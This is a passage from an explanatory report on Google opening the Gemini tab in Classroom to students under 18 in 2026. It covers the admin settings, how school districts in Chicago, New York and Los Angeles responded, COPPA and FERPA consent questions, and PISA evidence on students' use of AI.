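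Google recommended the last arrangement, a separate unit, to schools that wanted to keep the tab from younger students. This arrangement doesn't affect the Gemini app, so both students in that district could still open the chatbot on its own website, as they could before August. To block the 11-year-old from Gemini entirely, the administrator would also have to turn off the app for the middle school.

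None of these four 11-year-olds got the full tab. Students their age got it only where the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook were both on for younger students and nobody had turned the tab off. With the app on but Notebook off, an 11-year-old would get everything except the class notebooks, like the 17-year-old in the second district.

### What a student can do in the tab

Students open the tab from Classroom's navigation bar. A picture in Google's June announcement shows a page headed "Learn and study with Google AI", with cards for help with a topic, quizzes, flashcards, study guides, images and NotebookLM (since renamed Gemini Notebook).

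A sixth grader with a worksheet on volcanoes, for example, can click a suggested prompt for making flashcards and choose the worksheet. Gemini then writes the flashcards from the worksheet and the class materials. Practice quizzes and study guides work in much the same way.

In *Google is officially bringing Gemini in Classroom to students of all ages*, Humphrey (2026), who writes for a website about Google's laptops, welcomed the end of copying and pasting between Classroom and the chatbot.

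The "Learn with Gemini" option on the Classroom homepage lets students open the same tools without going to the Gemini tab first. Both the tab's setting and the Gemini app must be on.

Google's August notice doesn't mention the image card. Torney and Jiang both list images among the things students can make through the tab.

A student can create a notebook for a class and add or remove documents. In the version that college students got in April, a notebook held up to 50 documents. Google promised that a notebook's answers would be "based strictly on their class content", which would make it a narrower tool than the chatbot.

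In June Google also announced "study notebooks", a feature of the Gemini app that is easily confused with these. A student takes a quiz meant to find gaps in their knowledge, and Gemini then plans a series of short lessons. Google said at the time that study notebooks would reach school accounts, including those of students under 18, within weeks. The August notice did not include them.

The suggested prompts take students out of Classroom and into the Gemini app, where they can continue the conversation, as Google (2026) explained in April. Nothing in the August notice suggests a separate chatbot for children. Google called the tab "a guided space", and Humphrey called it a "guardrailed study buddy", but both descriptions fit the first prompt better than the conversation that may follow. Once Gemini has made the flashcards, the sixth grader can ask it about something other than volcanoes.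 The student is using the under-18 version of the ordinary chatbot, which has stricter content rules but doesn't limit the conversation to the original topic.

The link to class materials also makes it easier to misuse the chatbot for homework, because the prompt that helps Gemini write a relevant quiz also gives it the whole assignment. Common Sense Media's January tests predate the new prompts, but Gemini completed worksheets in those tests, which suggests that a student could get the finished worksheet by asking for it in the next message.

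Google's instructions don't describe a way for a teacher to turn the tab off for one class or one assignment. An English teacher who wanted an essay written without AI would have to ask the students not to use the tab, or ask the administrator to turn it off for a whole unit or group.

### What was new for students under 18

Students whose schools allowed the Gemini app already had many of these functions. For example, they could upload a worksheet and ask for flashcards. With the tab, they no longer had to upload the worksheet.

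Students already had some access to AI that worked from class materials, because teachers could assign them Gems and notebooks. Google (2025) had supplied templates for Gems, such as "Quiz me" and "Study partner", and said that teacher-made tools would help "keep educators in the loop" when students used AI.

With the tab, students under 18 no longer had to wait for a teacher to set this up. They could also make a personal notebook for each class. Until then, only adults in higher education could do so, which excluded 18-year-olds still in high school.

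The tab's position in Classroom may matter as much as its functions. Students had to seek out the Gemini app, but they visit Classroom to check their homework, so a student who had never thought of using a chatbot could now find one next to an assignment. More students would probably try it as a result, although Google has published no figures on use before and after the change.

One part of the update was new for college students too: the prompts that fill themselves in with an assignment's text.

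### Did Google switch on a chatbot for every child?

The Gemini tab was available only in districts that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. Some of the coverage gave the impression that every student had access. Education Week wrote in its headline that Google had made its chatbot available to "All Students", though Jiang's article under that headline explains the limit. Torney writes that Google switched on the chatbot for "many" student accounts, then gives the same limit.

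Google switched on the tab but did not change the chatbot's own settings, so students who had only Gemini Notebook still couldn't use the chatbot.

Google's account describes the settings accurately but makes the schools' role sound more deliberate than it may have been. Schools that let 17-year-olds use the Gemini app were making a decision about the app, and in 2025 they could not have chosen to allow the tab as well, because Google had closed it to students that age. According to Torney, several administrators told The New York Times that they learned of the change only after it happened. Whether earlier consent from parents or schools covered younger students' use of the tab is a separate legal question.

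Google has not published the number of students who gained access to the tab, and neither Jiang nor Torney gives a figure. Google's worldwide total of Classroom users can't be used instead because it includes teachers, college students and children in schools where Gemini was off. The count would need to cover only students under 18 who had the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook turned on and whose administrators had left the tab on. Google could probably work this out from the settings in its own system, but outsiders cannot.

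## How schools found out and what they did, August to October 2026

Two days after Google's notice of 4 August, Humphrey reported the change on the laptop website Chrome Unboxed, so technicians who follow the site had a few days' warning. The New York Times reported it to a general audience on 14 August, four days after the tab began to appear. PULSE's *Google Turns On Gemini A.I. for Students Using Its Classroom App* (2026), a page that tracks news coverage, lists three other outlets that covered the subject that day. One of them, LancasterOnline, asked Gemini its questions about AI in classrooms.

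Administrators told the Times that they had learned of the change only afterward. Their accounts are important because Google writes its notices for people in their position, but Torney, who summarized the report, mentioned only "several" administrators and didn't say where they worked.

### A principal in Ohio and a district in North Carolina

Jiang reported a similar case in Education Week on 1 September. Michael Martin, the new principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, learned about the change from a news story, not from Google or official district channels. Principals normally depend on their district to pass on Google's notices, so his experience shows a communication gap between the district and the school at least as much as one between Google and the district. The gap was awkward in Ohio, where a state requirement for district AI policies had just taken effect.

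Jiang writes that Gemini is off at Plymouth because, as Martin put it, teachers "as a whole haven't been trained to use it". But photo captions in the same article describe students at the school using the Gemini app for the first time on Friday, 28 August, while Simon Sharick, a social studies teacher, showed them how to write prompts.

Both accounts could be true. An administrator may have turned the app on only for Sharick's students, the students may have used personal accounts, or the school may have turned Gemini off after the lesson. Jiang doesn't explain, so Plymouth is not a clear example of a school that either kept or refused Gemini.

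Cumberland County, North Carolina, was better prepared. Shameka Joyner, an elementary school principal there, said the district had trained principals, counselors and teachers in AI literacy over the summer. Jiang doesn't report whether the district let its students use Gemini.

Joyner thought access should depend on a student's cognitive ability and academic skills as well as age. To arrange that, an administrator would have to put the chosen students in a separate group. Joyner also feared that teachers could lose their creativity and professional judgment if they relied too heavily on AI.

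### Did schools have enough notice?

Justin Reich, who studies education technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Jiang that staff normally have time to weigh a new feature's benefits and drawbacks before a school adopts it. He objected to the August change's implication that schools must manage technological change "whenever the tech industry decides we have to deal with it".

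District technology officers had similar complaints. *Google Gemini in Classrooms*, a blog essay by SmarterArticles (2026), quotes Derek Moore, chief technology officer of the Palo Alto school district in California, on the pace of Google's AI changes: "It feels like we're the last to know." Like Torney, James O'Hagan, who directs digital services for the Glendale-River Hills district in Wisconsin, wanted Google to ask permission first.

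Google replied that it had given notice in June and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. The tab first appeared 46 days after the June post, and nearly all of those days fell in the summer vacation. Administrators who waited to learn the starting date and the default setting had six days' notice.

Neither Reich nor Google says how long vetting usually takes. New York City describes its own review but gives no duration. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, in which the head of the city's schools sets out its AI policy, says every vendor must sign an agreement about student information, explain what data it collects and meet recognized security standards. The review currently covers only privacy and security, so a product can pass without anyone establishing that it helps children learn. The city wants to add checks for bias, fairness and educational value.

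Large districts take months to decide whether students should use AI at all. New York proposed guidelines in March and announced its final policy in September. Los Angeles has scheduled AI committee meetings until April 2027. Both were writing rules for many products, so a small district could probably judge one tool faster. Six days would still be too short to consult teachers and parents, and consulting them within 46 days would be difficult in summer.

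Google's point about the off switch is stronger, because a district could turn off the tab and then take as long as it needed to vet it. It could even have turned the tab off in June, since Google left earlier switch-offs in place. Chicago administrators had 20 days between the full notice and the first day of school on 24 August.

But a district that wanted the tab could have turned it on just as easily. Slow vetting is a reason to start with it off, because students lose little by waiting a few months for automatic flashcards, and a school can't undo a harmful conversation it discovers later. Google's best answer is that these schools had already allowed Gemini or Gemini Notebook, but that is persuasive only where a district had made that choice deliberately.

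Turning off the tab also left Gemini available elsewhere. Tammy Wincup, chief executive of Securly, told Jiang that administrators had to play "whack-a-mole" to find where students could use it. Securly provides online safety services to more than 26,000 schools and has a commercial interest in the problem, but Google has separate switches for the app, Notebook and the tab, which supports her description.

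### What other companies allow

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave school students less access than Google did. The table shows their rules at the start of September, as Jiang described them.

| Chatbot | Students who could use it through school | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, through the Classroom tab | All ages, where the school already allowed the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook | On |
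| Microsoft Copilot | Aged 13 and over | Off |
| ChatGPT | None in OpenAI's free workspace for teachers | Not applicable |
| Claude | None | Not applicable |

Microsoft is the closest comparison, because it also offers a chatbot on school-managed accounts. Its rules show that a company can offer one and still wait for each school's decision. Microsoft also bars younger children from using the chatbot, even if their school wants them to have it.

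OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, but students use it through personal accounts, so schools can't manage its settings. A school can block the website on its own laptops, but it can't search a student's conversations afterward, as it can with Gemini. The lack of a school version doesn't mean that students use ChatGPT less.

Anthropic bars minors from Claude and designs its classroom product for teachers. According to SmarterArticles, it launched Claude for Teachers on 14 July, giving verified K-12 educators in the United States free access to premium features. Teachers can use it to plan lessons that match their state's academic standards.

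Jiang calls Gemini the only AI chatbot available to K-12 students of all ages, though young children did use other kinds of AI at school. Chicago's elementary schools, for example, have an AI-assisted reading tool called Amira.

### Chicago drops its high school plan

Chicago Public Schools had planned to give high school students Gemini through their Google Classroom accounts in the 2026–27 school year. Teachers learned the week before classes began that the district had dropped the plan, as Eng (2026) reported in *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year*.

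The district and its critics disagree about what led to the decision. Illinois Families for Public Schools, a nonprofit, welcomed a "rapid reversal" and suggested that its campaign had helped. It had begun telling parents about the plan in early August, and on 13 August it gave them an online tool for writing to the district. Chicago officials say they made the decision in May. By their account, teachers in three schools had tried Gemini, and the district's AI committees had questioned whether the district was ready for it.

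If the officials are right, Chicago decided before both the parents' campaign and Google's June announcement, but Eng cites only the officials for the date. Either way, the district was canceling its own plan for high schools, so its decision is weak evidence that it was reacting to Google's new default.

Some Chicago high schools could still get Gemini during the year, as a district document describes working with individual schools on "potential rollouts tailored to their specific needs". The nonprofit wants to know how much student data the district shares with Google. It has also asked school board candidates to pledge a three-year pause on generative AI, and half of them had signed by 24 August.

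### New York pauses AI through eighth grade

The country's two largest school districts both announced restrictions on 2 September, as Klein (2026) reported in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* New York's restrictions are more detailed.

New York City's own documents set a moratorium on student use of AI for the 2026–27 school year, from 2-K, a preschool program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 children, two thirds of the city's public school students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Some reports describe the policy as a ban on student use of AI, and others as a ban from kindergarten to eighth grade.

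In those grades, the policy bars students from using any software with generative AI. This rules out the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook and the Classroom tab. Students with disabilities and those learning English can keep the tools they need. The city also bans "companion chatbots" in every grade.

High school students can use generative AI only for approved purposes. The city has chosen five products for trials, and Gemini is not one of them:

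- Quill, for close reading and the use of evidence in English classes, for up to 15 minutes a week.
- Edia, which coaches students through math problems step by step, for up to 20 minutes a week and never as homework.
- Brisk Teaching, for practice with texts or videos the teacher has selected, for up to 40 minutes a week.
- Playlab, for AI applications built around particular assignments, with no more than two assignments a term.
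- Intel AI-Ready Schools, for semester-long projects on problems in the community, for one class period a week.

The trials can include at most 50,000 students, about one in six of the city's high schoolers, and no more than five classes in any school. Each student can take part in only one trial, and a trained teacher must supervise. Students in career programs such as computer science may also use certain AI tools under supervision. Samuels doesn't name those tools, so the policy doesn't expressly exclude Gemini from every high school classroom.

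All high school students must complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its risks and its appropriate uses. Teachers may still plan lessons with approved AI tools, but they may not use AI for grading or for decisions about a student's placement or graduation. In April 2027, a group of students, parents, teachers and outside experts will recommend what to do next.

New York's restrictions grew out of a dispute that began well before August. According to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, the city's draft in March sorted AI uses by risk, like a traffic light, and put almost all student use in the yellow category, leaving the decision to individual teachers. After intense opposition, Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". The district paused software purchases over the summer. Neither the mayor's announcement nor the chancellor's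 policy page mentions Google, so the August change may have added to the pressure but did not start it.

### Los Angeles blocks AI on school devices

Los Angeles went further than New York by including high schools in its block. Officials told a school board committee on 2 September that they had blocked generative AI for every student on district laptops and tablets. The block affects an estimated 378,000 students, according to Dale in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Until then, students aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools after completing a lesson on responsible online behavior and reading the district's rules.

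A district spokesperson confirmed to K-12 Dive that the restriction applies to the 2026–27 school year, while the district reviews safeguards and how best to use AI in teaching. Officials had told the board that it would last "until further notice", so an extension is possible. Teachers can still use AI on district devices.

Los Angeles enforces the block with Lightspeed, a web filter that stops students from opening any site or app it classifies as an AI tool. The district uses similar software on tablets. The block also works on a student's own computer if the student signs in with a district profile. Without that sign-in, the district has no rule against using AI for schoolwork on personal devices and no technical way to prevent it.

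Board members had not known about the block. In June they had voted unanimously to limit screen time, but their resolution set no limits on AI and instead created the committee to recommend a policy. Senior administrators then imposed the block on their own authority, as Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, thought the previous year's policy still applied. She and her colleague Nick Melvoin didn't object to the block, but Melvoin was uncomfortable that the decision had not come from the board.

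Parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens came to the meeting to demand a moratorium but learned that one was already in place. Some changed their prepared remarks at the podium to thank the district instead.

Like Google, Los Angeles administrators changed what students could use before the people responsible for the policy knew, which is what districts had disliked about Google's change. The administrators' change was more cautious than Google's because it removed access while the committee deliberated, but it also took approved tools away from older students whose schools may have had good uses for them.

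### The case for keeping Gemini

Martin, the Plymouth principal, argued that nearly all of his students could already use Gemini on their smartphones. "It's not who has AI," he told Jiang. "It's who is learning to use AI." If students will use a chatbot anyway, blocking it at school may only mean that they use it without a teacher. Students in Sharick's class instead practiced writing prompts under supervision.

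Torney opposed Google's default but shared part of Martin's concern, because most teenagers have probably never talked with a teacher about what it means to understand AI. New York's required lessons address this, but 90 minutes a year leaves little time for practice.

The smartphone argument is strongest for high school students and doesn't justify giving Gemini to kindergartners, few of whom have their own phones. It also supports supervised lessons better than a tab that students can open whenever they like. Arman Jaffer, chief executive of Brisk Teaching, told Jiang that students use Gemini differently from how teachers think they do. His company sells AI tools that run alongside Google's and is taking part in New York's trials, so he benefits if schools prefer tools that teachers control.

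Some educators also warned that broad bans could remove tools that help students who have disabilities or are learning English, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). New York made exceptions for both groups. Neither Dale nor Blume mentions such exceptions in Los Angeles.

Bans are also hard to carry out. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) called it "very difficult" to keep students away from a technology that companies are adding to so many of schools' programs. *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI* (Rubin) reported that Fairfax County, Virginia, had already built a browser plug-in to hide the AI answers in Google's search results from students.

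## Children's data and who may consent for them

When a school district gives students Gemini, Google receives information about them, including whatever they type into the chatbot. If a student is under 13, US law requires an adult to consent before a company collects that information. The adult is often a school employee, and the child's parents may never hear about the consent.

### Two federal laws

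The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) protects education records, such as grades, for students of every age. A school normally needs a parent's written consent to disclose personal information from these records. It can share them with a company without that consent if the company acts as a "school official", a legal category that includes outside vendors doing work for the school. The school must still keep control of the data.

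That condition rules out most ordinary chatbots. Vance, a privacy expert, told Education Week (2025) that without parental consent, schools can't tell students to use consumer services that handle their data in ways the school can't control. This applies to homework as well as lessons. Gemini on a school account is easier to defend because Google agrees in its contract to act as a school official and comply with FERPA.

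The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, covers only children under 13. It applies to companies that aim an online service at children or know they are collecting a child's personal information. These companies must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting that information. Parents can later see what a company has collected, have it deleted and stop further collection. A student who turns 13 loses COPPA's protection, even if younger schoolmates using the same software still have it.

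The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, has allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf since it wrote the original rule in 1999. Some commenters had feared that a class could not go online if one or two parents failed to reply. The FTC answered that a company must first tell the school what it collects and how it uses and discloses the information. If the school then authorizes the collection, the company "can presume" that the school has the parents' consent and doesn't have to check whether anyone asked them.

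A school can consent to the collection of children's information only for educational purposes. A company that collects information with that consent may not use it for unrelated commercial purposes.

### What the FTC settled in 2025

In January 2024 the FTC proposed writing school consent into the COPPA rule, with a definition of a "school-authorized education purpose". It left both out of its final version, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), because the Department of Education was planning to revise its FERPA regulations and the FTC didn't want the two sets of rules to conflict. The FTC promised to keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

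K-12 Dive reported that districts can still consent in place of parents when a company uses the data only for education. But the rule doesn't define which uses are educational and which are commercial. The FTC first asked the public about educational technology in July 2019, and the question was still open seven years later, when Google introduced the student tab.

PIPC, a privacy organization, wants the COPPA rule to allow schools to consent to the collection of children's data. In *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts*, it called the FTC's reason for leaving school consent out "a flimsy excuse." PIPC argues that without school consent, teachers might give up useful software, and parents would have to judge complicated data risks product by product.

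The FTC did settle other matters, and now requires companies to get parental consent before they use children's data for targeted advertising or disclose it to third parties. Its definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers, such as those that let a computer recognize a person automatically. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes, so these were in force by August.

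### Google's contract with schools

Under Google's standard contract for schools, last changed in October 2025, a district that lets children under 13 use the services consents under COPPA to the data collection described in Google's privacy notice (Google, 2025). Someone at the district gives that consent by clicking to accept the contract. The district is also responsible for any other consents and notices the law requires. Some districts have negotiated their own contracts, which may differ.

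Google treats its additional services differently, requiring schools to get parents' permission before students under 18 use them. This rule is stricter than COPPA because it includes teenagers. Since September 2024, schools have also had to reconfirm this permission every year, according to Chico State's *Google Workspace Additional Services Requiring Parental Consent*.

| | Core services | Additional services |
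|---|---|---|
| Examples | Classroom, Gemini app, Gemini Notebook | Google Search, YouTube, Maps |
| Who must consent for a student under 18 | The school | A parent |
| When Google launches a new one | May come on automatically | Stays off in K-12 schools |
| Advertising | None | Possible, but not personalized for K-12 students |
| Use of student data | Mainly to run, secure and maintain the services | Also to develop new services |

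A school can thus approve a chatbot for a six-year-old without a parent's permission but needs that permission for Google Maps. The categories reflect Google's terms for handling data, which are better for Gemini, and don't indicate what a product might tell a child.

Google calls it a "best practice" for schools to ask parents about core services too, and supplies a letter they can send home. The letter lists Gemini for Education and Gemini Notebook as core services, alongside Drive and Gmail. Parents sign once for the whole account, and if they refuse, the child gets no account. Parents who sign can later ask the school to limit particular services, but the letter has no box for declining Gemini alone.

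In the same letter, Google repeats its promises not to train generative AI models on students' data from core services or use it for advertising. Google can still use the data for purposes other than answering students' questions. It distinguishes what students write and store from "service data", which includes their settings and account activity. Google may use service data to recommend features and to improve other services a student requests.

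### One 11-year-old's account

The Utah state school board's agreement with Google didn't by itself give an 11-year-old at a public middle school access to Gemini, because schools kept control of the settings.

A middle school student's district accepted Google's contract when it set up its accounts, perhaps before she started kindergarten. In doing so, it consented under COPPA on behalf of the parents of every child under 13, including hers. In spring 2026, an administrator turned on the Gemini app for the middle school but left the Classroom tab's setting unchanged because the tab was still closed to minors. Google opened the tab to her on 10 August. When she returned from vacation, she clicked a prompt about a science worksheet and started typing.

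A student's parents may have signed Google's letter when she enrolled. If the school didn't use the letter, Google's contract didn't require anyone to ask her parents about Gemini. SmarterArticles uses Utah as an example of how many decisions can be made before a parent is involved.

### Did earlier permission cover the new tab?

SmarterArticles argues that districts had consented for adult students and that Google silently extended that consent to 11-year-olds in August. This is true of the tab's own setting, which had no effect on minors until then, but not of the Gemini app, which schools had been able to open to 11-year-olds since June 2025. The Utah administrator knowingly opened the app to students that young.

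Google has a good argument that the district's permission was enough. COPPA requires consent for collecting data, and the school had already allowed every Google AI product the tab gave the girl. The same company received her messages, for the same educational purpose and under the same privacy notice. The worksheet was the school's own material and was already stored in Classroom.

The contract also helps Google by permitting "commercially reasonable updates" and defining core services as whatever is on Google's current list. On paper, a district's consent therefore extends to core services that Google adds later. Google's template letter warns schools to notify parents and get consent before adding more services from the "additional" category, but it gives no such warning about core services.

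Arguably, a school can stand in for parents only if it makes a decision. Under the FTC's guidance, the company gives notice and the school then authorizes the collection. Before August, Google didn't let districts authorize the Gemini tab for an 11-year-old. Afterward, it treated a district's silence as enough authorization. If one click years ago approves everything Google later adds to its list, the school has nothing left to decide on parents' behalf.

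The COPPA rule also requires new consent when a company makes a material change in how it collects or uses a child's information. The tab arguably made such a change, because it put the chatbot beside the homework and supplied it with the assignment. A child who had never opened the Gemini app might now start telling the chatbot about herself.

On the narrow question of data, Google has the stronger case where a school had deliberately turned on Gemini for the child's grade. The child could already have typed the same things into the same chatbot, and a more convenient way to reach it is a weak example of a material change. Google's case is much weaker where the school had never made that choice. In a district where students had Gemini Notebook only because nobody had turned it off, the tab would have depended on two defaults, and nobody acting for the parents might have considered either.

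A court may have to examine these arguments, since the lawyers who sued Google in December allege privacy harms among others, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). But even if Google is right about consent, complying with COPPA wouldn't resolve the critics' main objection. The law regulates who may collect a child's information, so a chatbot that writes a child's essay can still fully comply with it.

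### Saved searches and personalized recommendations

Google announced another change to student accounts that raises the problem of consent more sharply. Its *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* describes two new settings that were to be added from November to Google Search and related services such as Maps and Translate. One saves a student's activity, and the other uses saved activity and general location to personalize what the student sees.

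The saved history can include searches, AI responses, uploaded images and files, and recordings of voice searches. Google gives the example of a student who returns to earlier searches during a multi-day research project. If personalized recommendations are on, a student who has searched for science topics might get explanations adapted to what they are studying. Google says it doesn't use the history to train generative AI models.

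Torney criticized the change in August because schools and students had to opt out of it. Opting out of saved history is also harder than opting out of personalized recommendations. An administrator can switch off the recommendations for everyone under 18, but this doesn't stop Google from saving their history or delete what it has already saved. The administrator can stop Google from saving Search history only by turning off the whole Search and Assistant service for those students. Students can turn off the history themselves and delete it at any time, so a school that wants its 11-year-olds to use the service without a stored record has to rely on each of them to change the setting.

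Search is an additional service, so the school needs the parents' own consent. Google has added a paragraph about the new settings to its template letter. Earlier versions probably didn't describe these settings, and parents who signed one agreed to the use of their child's information "only for the purposes described" in it. Google can't rely on the school's general consent to core services instead. A school could fix this by sending the new letter when it next reconfirms permission, but only for parents who sign before the settings reach their children.

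Google has postponed both settings until 2027 for schools in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria. It gives no reason.

### State rules

Some states add their own requirements. In New York, a district must have a data protection agreement with any company that receives student data, and a parent's permission can't replace it. A parent's signature on Google's letter for YouTube would therefore satisfy Google's contract, but it wouldn't by itself make it legal for a New York school to offer the service.

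Ohio regulates AI in schools more directly. The Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) required every school district to adopt a policy on AI by 1 July 2026. Charter schools, which Ohio calls community schools, and specialized science and technology schools had the same deadline. The law firm KJK describes Ohio as the first state to turn its advice on AI into a legal duty.

Ohio law required the state to write a model policy on appropriate use of AI by students and staff, which districts could adopt as their own. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools* also mentions evaluating vendor agreements and third-party AI tools. According to KJK, however, the policy leaves contracts for student data to each district.

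The deadline fell six days after Google's brief announcement in June and about five weeks before its full notice. It gave every Ohio district a reason to discuss AI before the tab appeared, but a district could have met it with a sensible policy on homework and cheating and still have had no rule for a new feature that is on by default. A more useful policy would name the person who checks vendors' notices and keep new AI features off until that person has reviewed them.

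### Internet subsidies and parental opt-outs

The federal government may also get involved through its funding for school internet connections. The E-Rate program, which dates from the 1990s, uses consumer fees to discount internet service for schools and libraries. It is the fifth-largest source of federal funding for schools, according to *Trump's support for AI in schools could be undercut* (Meltzer, 2026).

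The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the program, opened a review on 25 June 2026, the day Google announced that the tab would open to all ages. Its notice, *Ensuring Children's Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026), covers children's screen time and ways of "empowering parents" on networks that the program pays for. Meltzer reported in September that the commission might end the subsidies or make them conditional on schools limiting screen time. In November Meltzer described another possible condition, that schools let parents opt out.

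An opt-out could give parents more influence than COPPA does. It might apply to teenagers, and a school couldn't consent in the parents' place. Screen-time limits would be a much cruder response to Gemini, since they would restrict typing an essay as much as asking a chatbot to write it.

The threat to the subsidies worries school officials for other reasons. David Thurston oversees technology for 33 districts in San Bernardino County, California, which includes mountains and remote desert. NPR's *No internet, no screen time* (2026) reported that the county has built its network but still has to pay for internet access every month. FCC chairman Brendan Carr called for an end to E-Rate before President Trump chose him for the job. If the commission abolished the program, it would also lose its means of making schools offer an opt-out.

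## What the evidence says about learning with AI

Schools deciding what to do about the Gemini tab had little research on whether a chatbot helps children learn. On 8 September 2026, a month after the tab appeared, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published some of the broadest evidence so far on teenagers' use of AI for schoolwork. Teenagers who avoided chatbots generally scored higher than those who used them. Results are more mixed in experiments that compare students with and without AI, and depend on what the chatbot does and whether an adult guides the work.

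### AI use in the 2025 PISA tests

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in science, mathematics and reading. The 2025 round was the largest yet, with 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies (OECD, 2026), and the first since chatbots became common.

In OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, students reported how often they used AI chatbots such as ChatGPT to summarize a text they had to read, do preliminary research on a new topic, draft text for writing assignments, and "help me learn". The last use was the most common, and 46 percent of students in OECD countries reported it at least weekly. Only 14 percent said they never or almost never used AI for any of the four.

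The widest published gap is between students who never or almost never had AI draft their writing assignments and those who did so every day or almost every day. The first group averaged 509 points in science and the second 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The article equates the 28 points with roughly a year and a half of teaching. Both averages are adjusted for socio-economic status, so differences in family background, as PISA measures it, shouldn't account for the gap.

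The pattern was similar for summarizing and research, with students who didn't use AI generally scoring higher. Among students who did use AI for these tasks, those who used it between once a month and twice a week outscored those who used it rarely or daily.

Students who used AI "to help me learn" weekly scored about the same as non-users, while those who used it daily, or twice a month or less, scored lower. The Star reported that weekly users outscored everyone, including non-users, but the OECD chapter describes the scores of weekly users and non-users only as similar.

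Among daily AI users, students whose teachers regularly asked them to assess AI-generated information scored 13 points higher in science, The Star reported. But across all students, analysts found no such link after accounting for the socio-economic profile of students and their schools, according to a note in the OECD chapter. Disadvantaged students were less likely to get such lessons, so part of the 13 points may reflect better-off schools.

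### Why the gap doesn't show what AI did

PISA tested each student once and asked about their habits at the same time. It didn't assign anyone to use or avoid a chatbot. A student who finds science hard may use AI more for that reason, and would have scored lower anyway. Adjusting for family background doesn't remove this problem, because children from similar homes can differ greatly in how well they were doing before they started using a chatbot.

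Family background probably doesn't explain why students who didn't use AI for schoolwork scored higher. They tended to come from poorer homes, which usually means lower scores. Students who didn't use AI for summarizing, research or drafting were also more likely to seek help when they needed it than students who used it occasionally. Asking a teacher about a difficult chapter may help a student more than avoiding ChatGPT does.

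The choice of test is another reason for caution, because the 28-point gap is in science scores, while the students are grouped by how they write assignments. Having a chatbot write an essay could affect science scores if the student also avoids reading and thinking in science, but the link is indirect. The gap is probably due at least partly to other differences between students who hand over their writing and those who don't.

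Comparisons between countries don't settle whether AI helps or harms learning. Japan, Estonia, Korea and Singapore all rank among the top ten in all three subjects. Students in Japan and Estonia use AI for schoolwork relatively little, while Singapore's digital learning policy includes AI. Average science scores in OECD countries held steady between 2022 and 2025, as chatbots spread, but reading scores fell steeply, continuing a decline that began before ChatGPT existed.

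The OECD warns that the results "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use". Schools often hear that students who don't use AI will fall behind, and the results are still useful evidence against that claim because, at least in 2025, 15-year-olds who didn't use it were not behind in science.

PISA also can't show how Gemini compares with other chatbots. Its questions covered AI chatbots in general, and students answered them more than a year, or in some countries close to a year, before the Classroom tab opened to their age group.

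### How Guided Learning works

Andreas Schleicher, who directs PISA, compared learning to exercise, saying people don't get fit by watching sports. He wants AI to be a "scaffold, not a crutch". Google describes the purpose of Guided Learning in similar terms. Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google's AI lab, DeepMind, told Meltzer that AI models are normally trained as "helpful assistants that can do the work for the user", but that students have to do the work themselves to learn.

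McKee calls that work "productive struggle". A student tries a problem that is a little too hard, makes mistakes and has to find out why. The struggle stops being productive when the student is completely lost or gives up, so a good tutor must judge when to ask another question and when to explain.

Google trains its models to tutor through a project called LearnLM. It fine-tuned general Gemini models, training them further on examples of teaching conversations. According to a 2024 technical report, *LearnLM: Improving Gemini for Learning*, these examples included written instructions about how to teach. The model so learned to follow a teaching style that a developer or teacher specifies, such as asking one question at a time, instead of learning a single style for every lesson.

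Google has since built LearnLM's abilities into its main Gemini models. A presentation by Elharrar (2026) lists five principles that Google uses to evaluate this kind of teaching: get students to participate actively, present a manageable amount of information, help students reflect on their progress, stimulate curiosity, and adapt to the learner.

Google also had people compare LearnLM with other models on how well they guided students, corrected mistakes and kept to the facts. The reviewers significantly preferred LearnLM, according to Google Cloud. This is evidence that the model's replies look like good teaching, but researchers have to test students to find out whether the replies help them learn.

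An invented example shows the difference between the two modes. A seventh grader has to find the volume of a cylinder with a radius of 3 cm and a height of 10 cm, and types the problem into ordinary Gemini. The chatbot gives the formula, volume = π × radius² × height, puts in the numbers and calculates a volume of about 283 cubic centimeters. The student copies this down. The answer is right and the explanation may be excellent, but the student hasn't had to think about cylinders.

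In Guided Learning, Gemini might first ask what shape the base is and how to find its area. The student makes a common mistake and calculates the circumference, 2 × π × 3, or about 18.8. Gemini then asks, without correcting the student, whether this number measures the distance around the circle or the space inside it. The student sees the mistake and works out π × 3², or about 28.3 square centimeters. Gemini then asks how many layers, each 1 cm thick, would fill the cylinder. The student says ten, multiplies, and also gets 283.

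Both worksheets now have the same answer, so a teacher marking them couldn't tell which student understood it. A test a week later, with a new cylinder and no chatbot, would show the difference. The example also depends on the student cooperating. A student who only wants to finish can go back to ordinary Gemini after the first question, as Common Sense Media found.

### Better practice, worse exams

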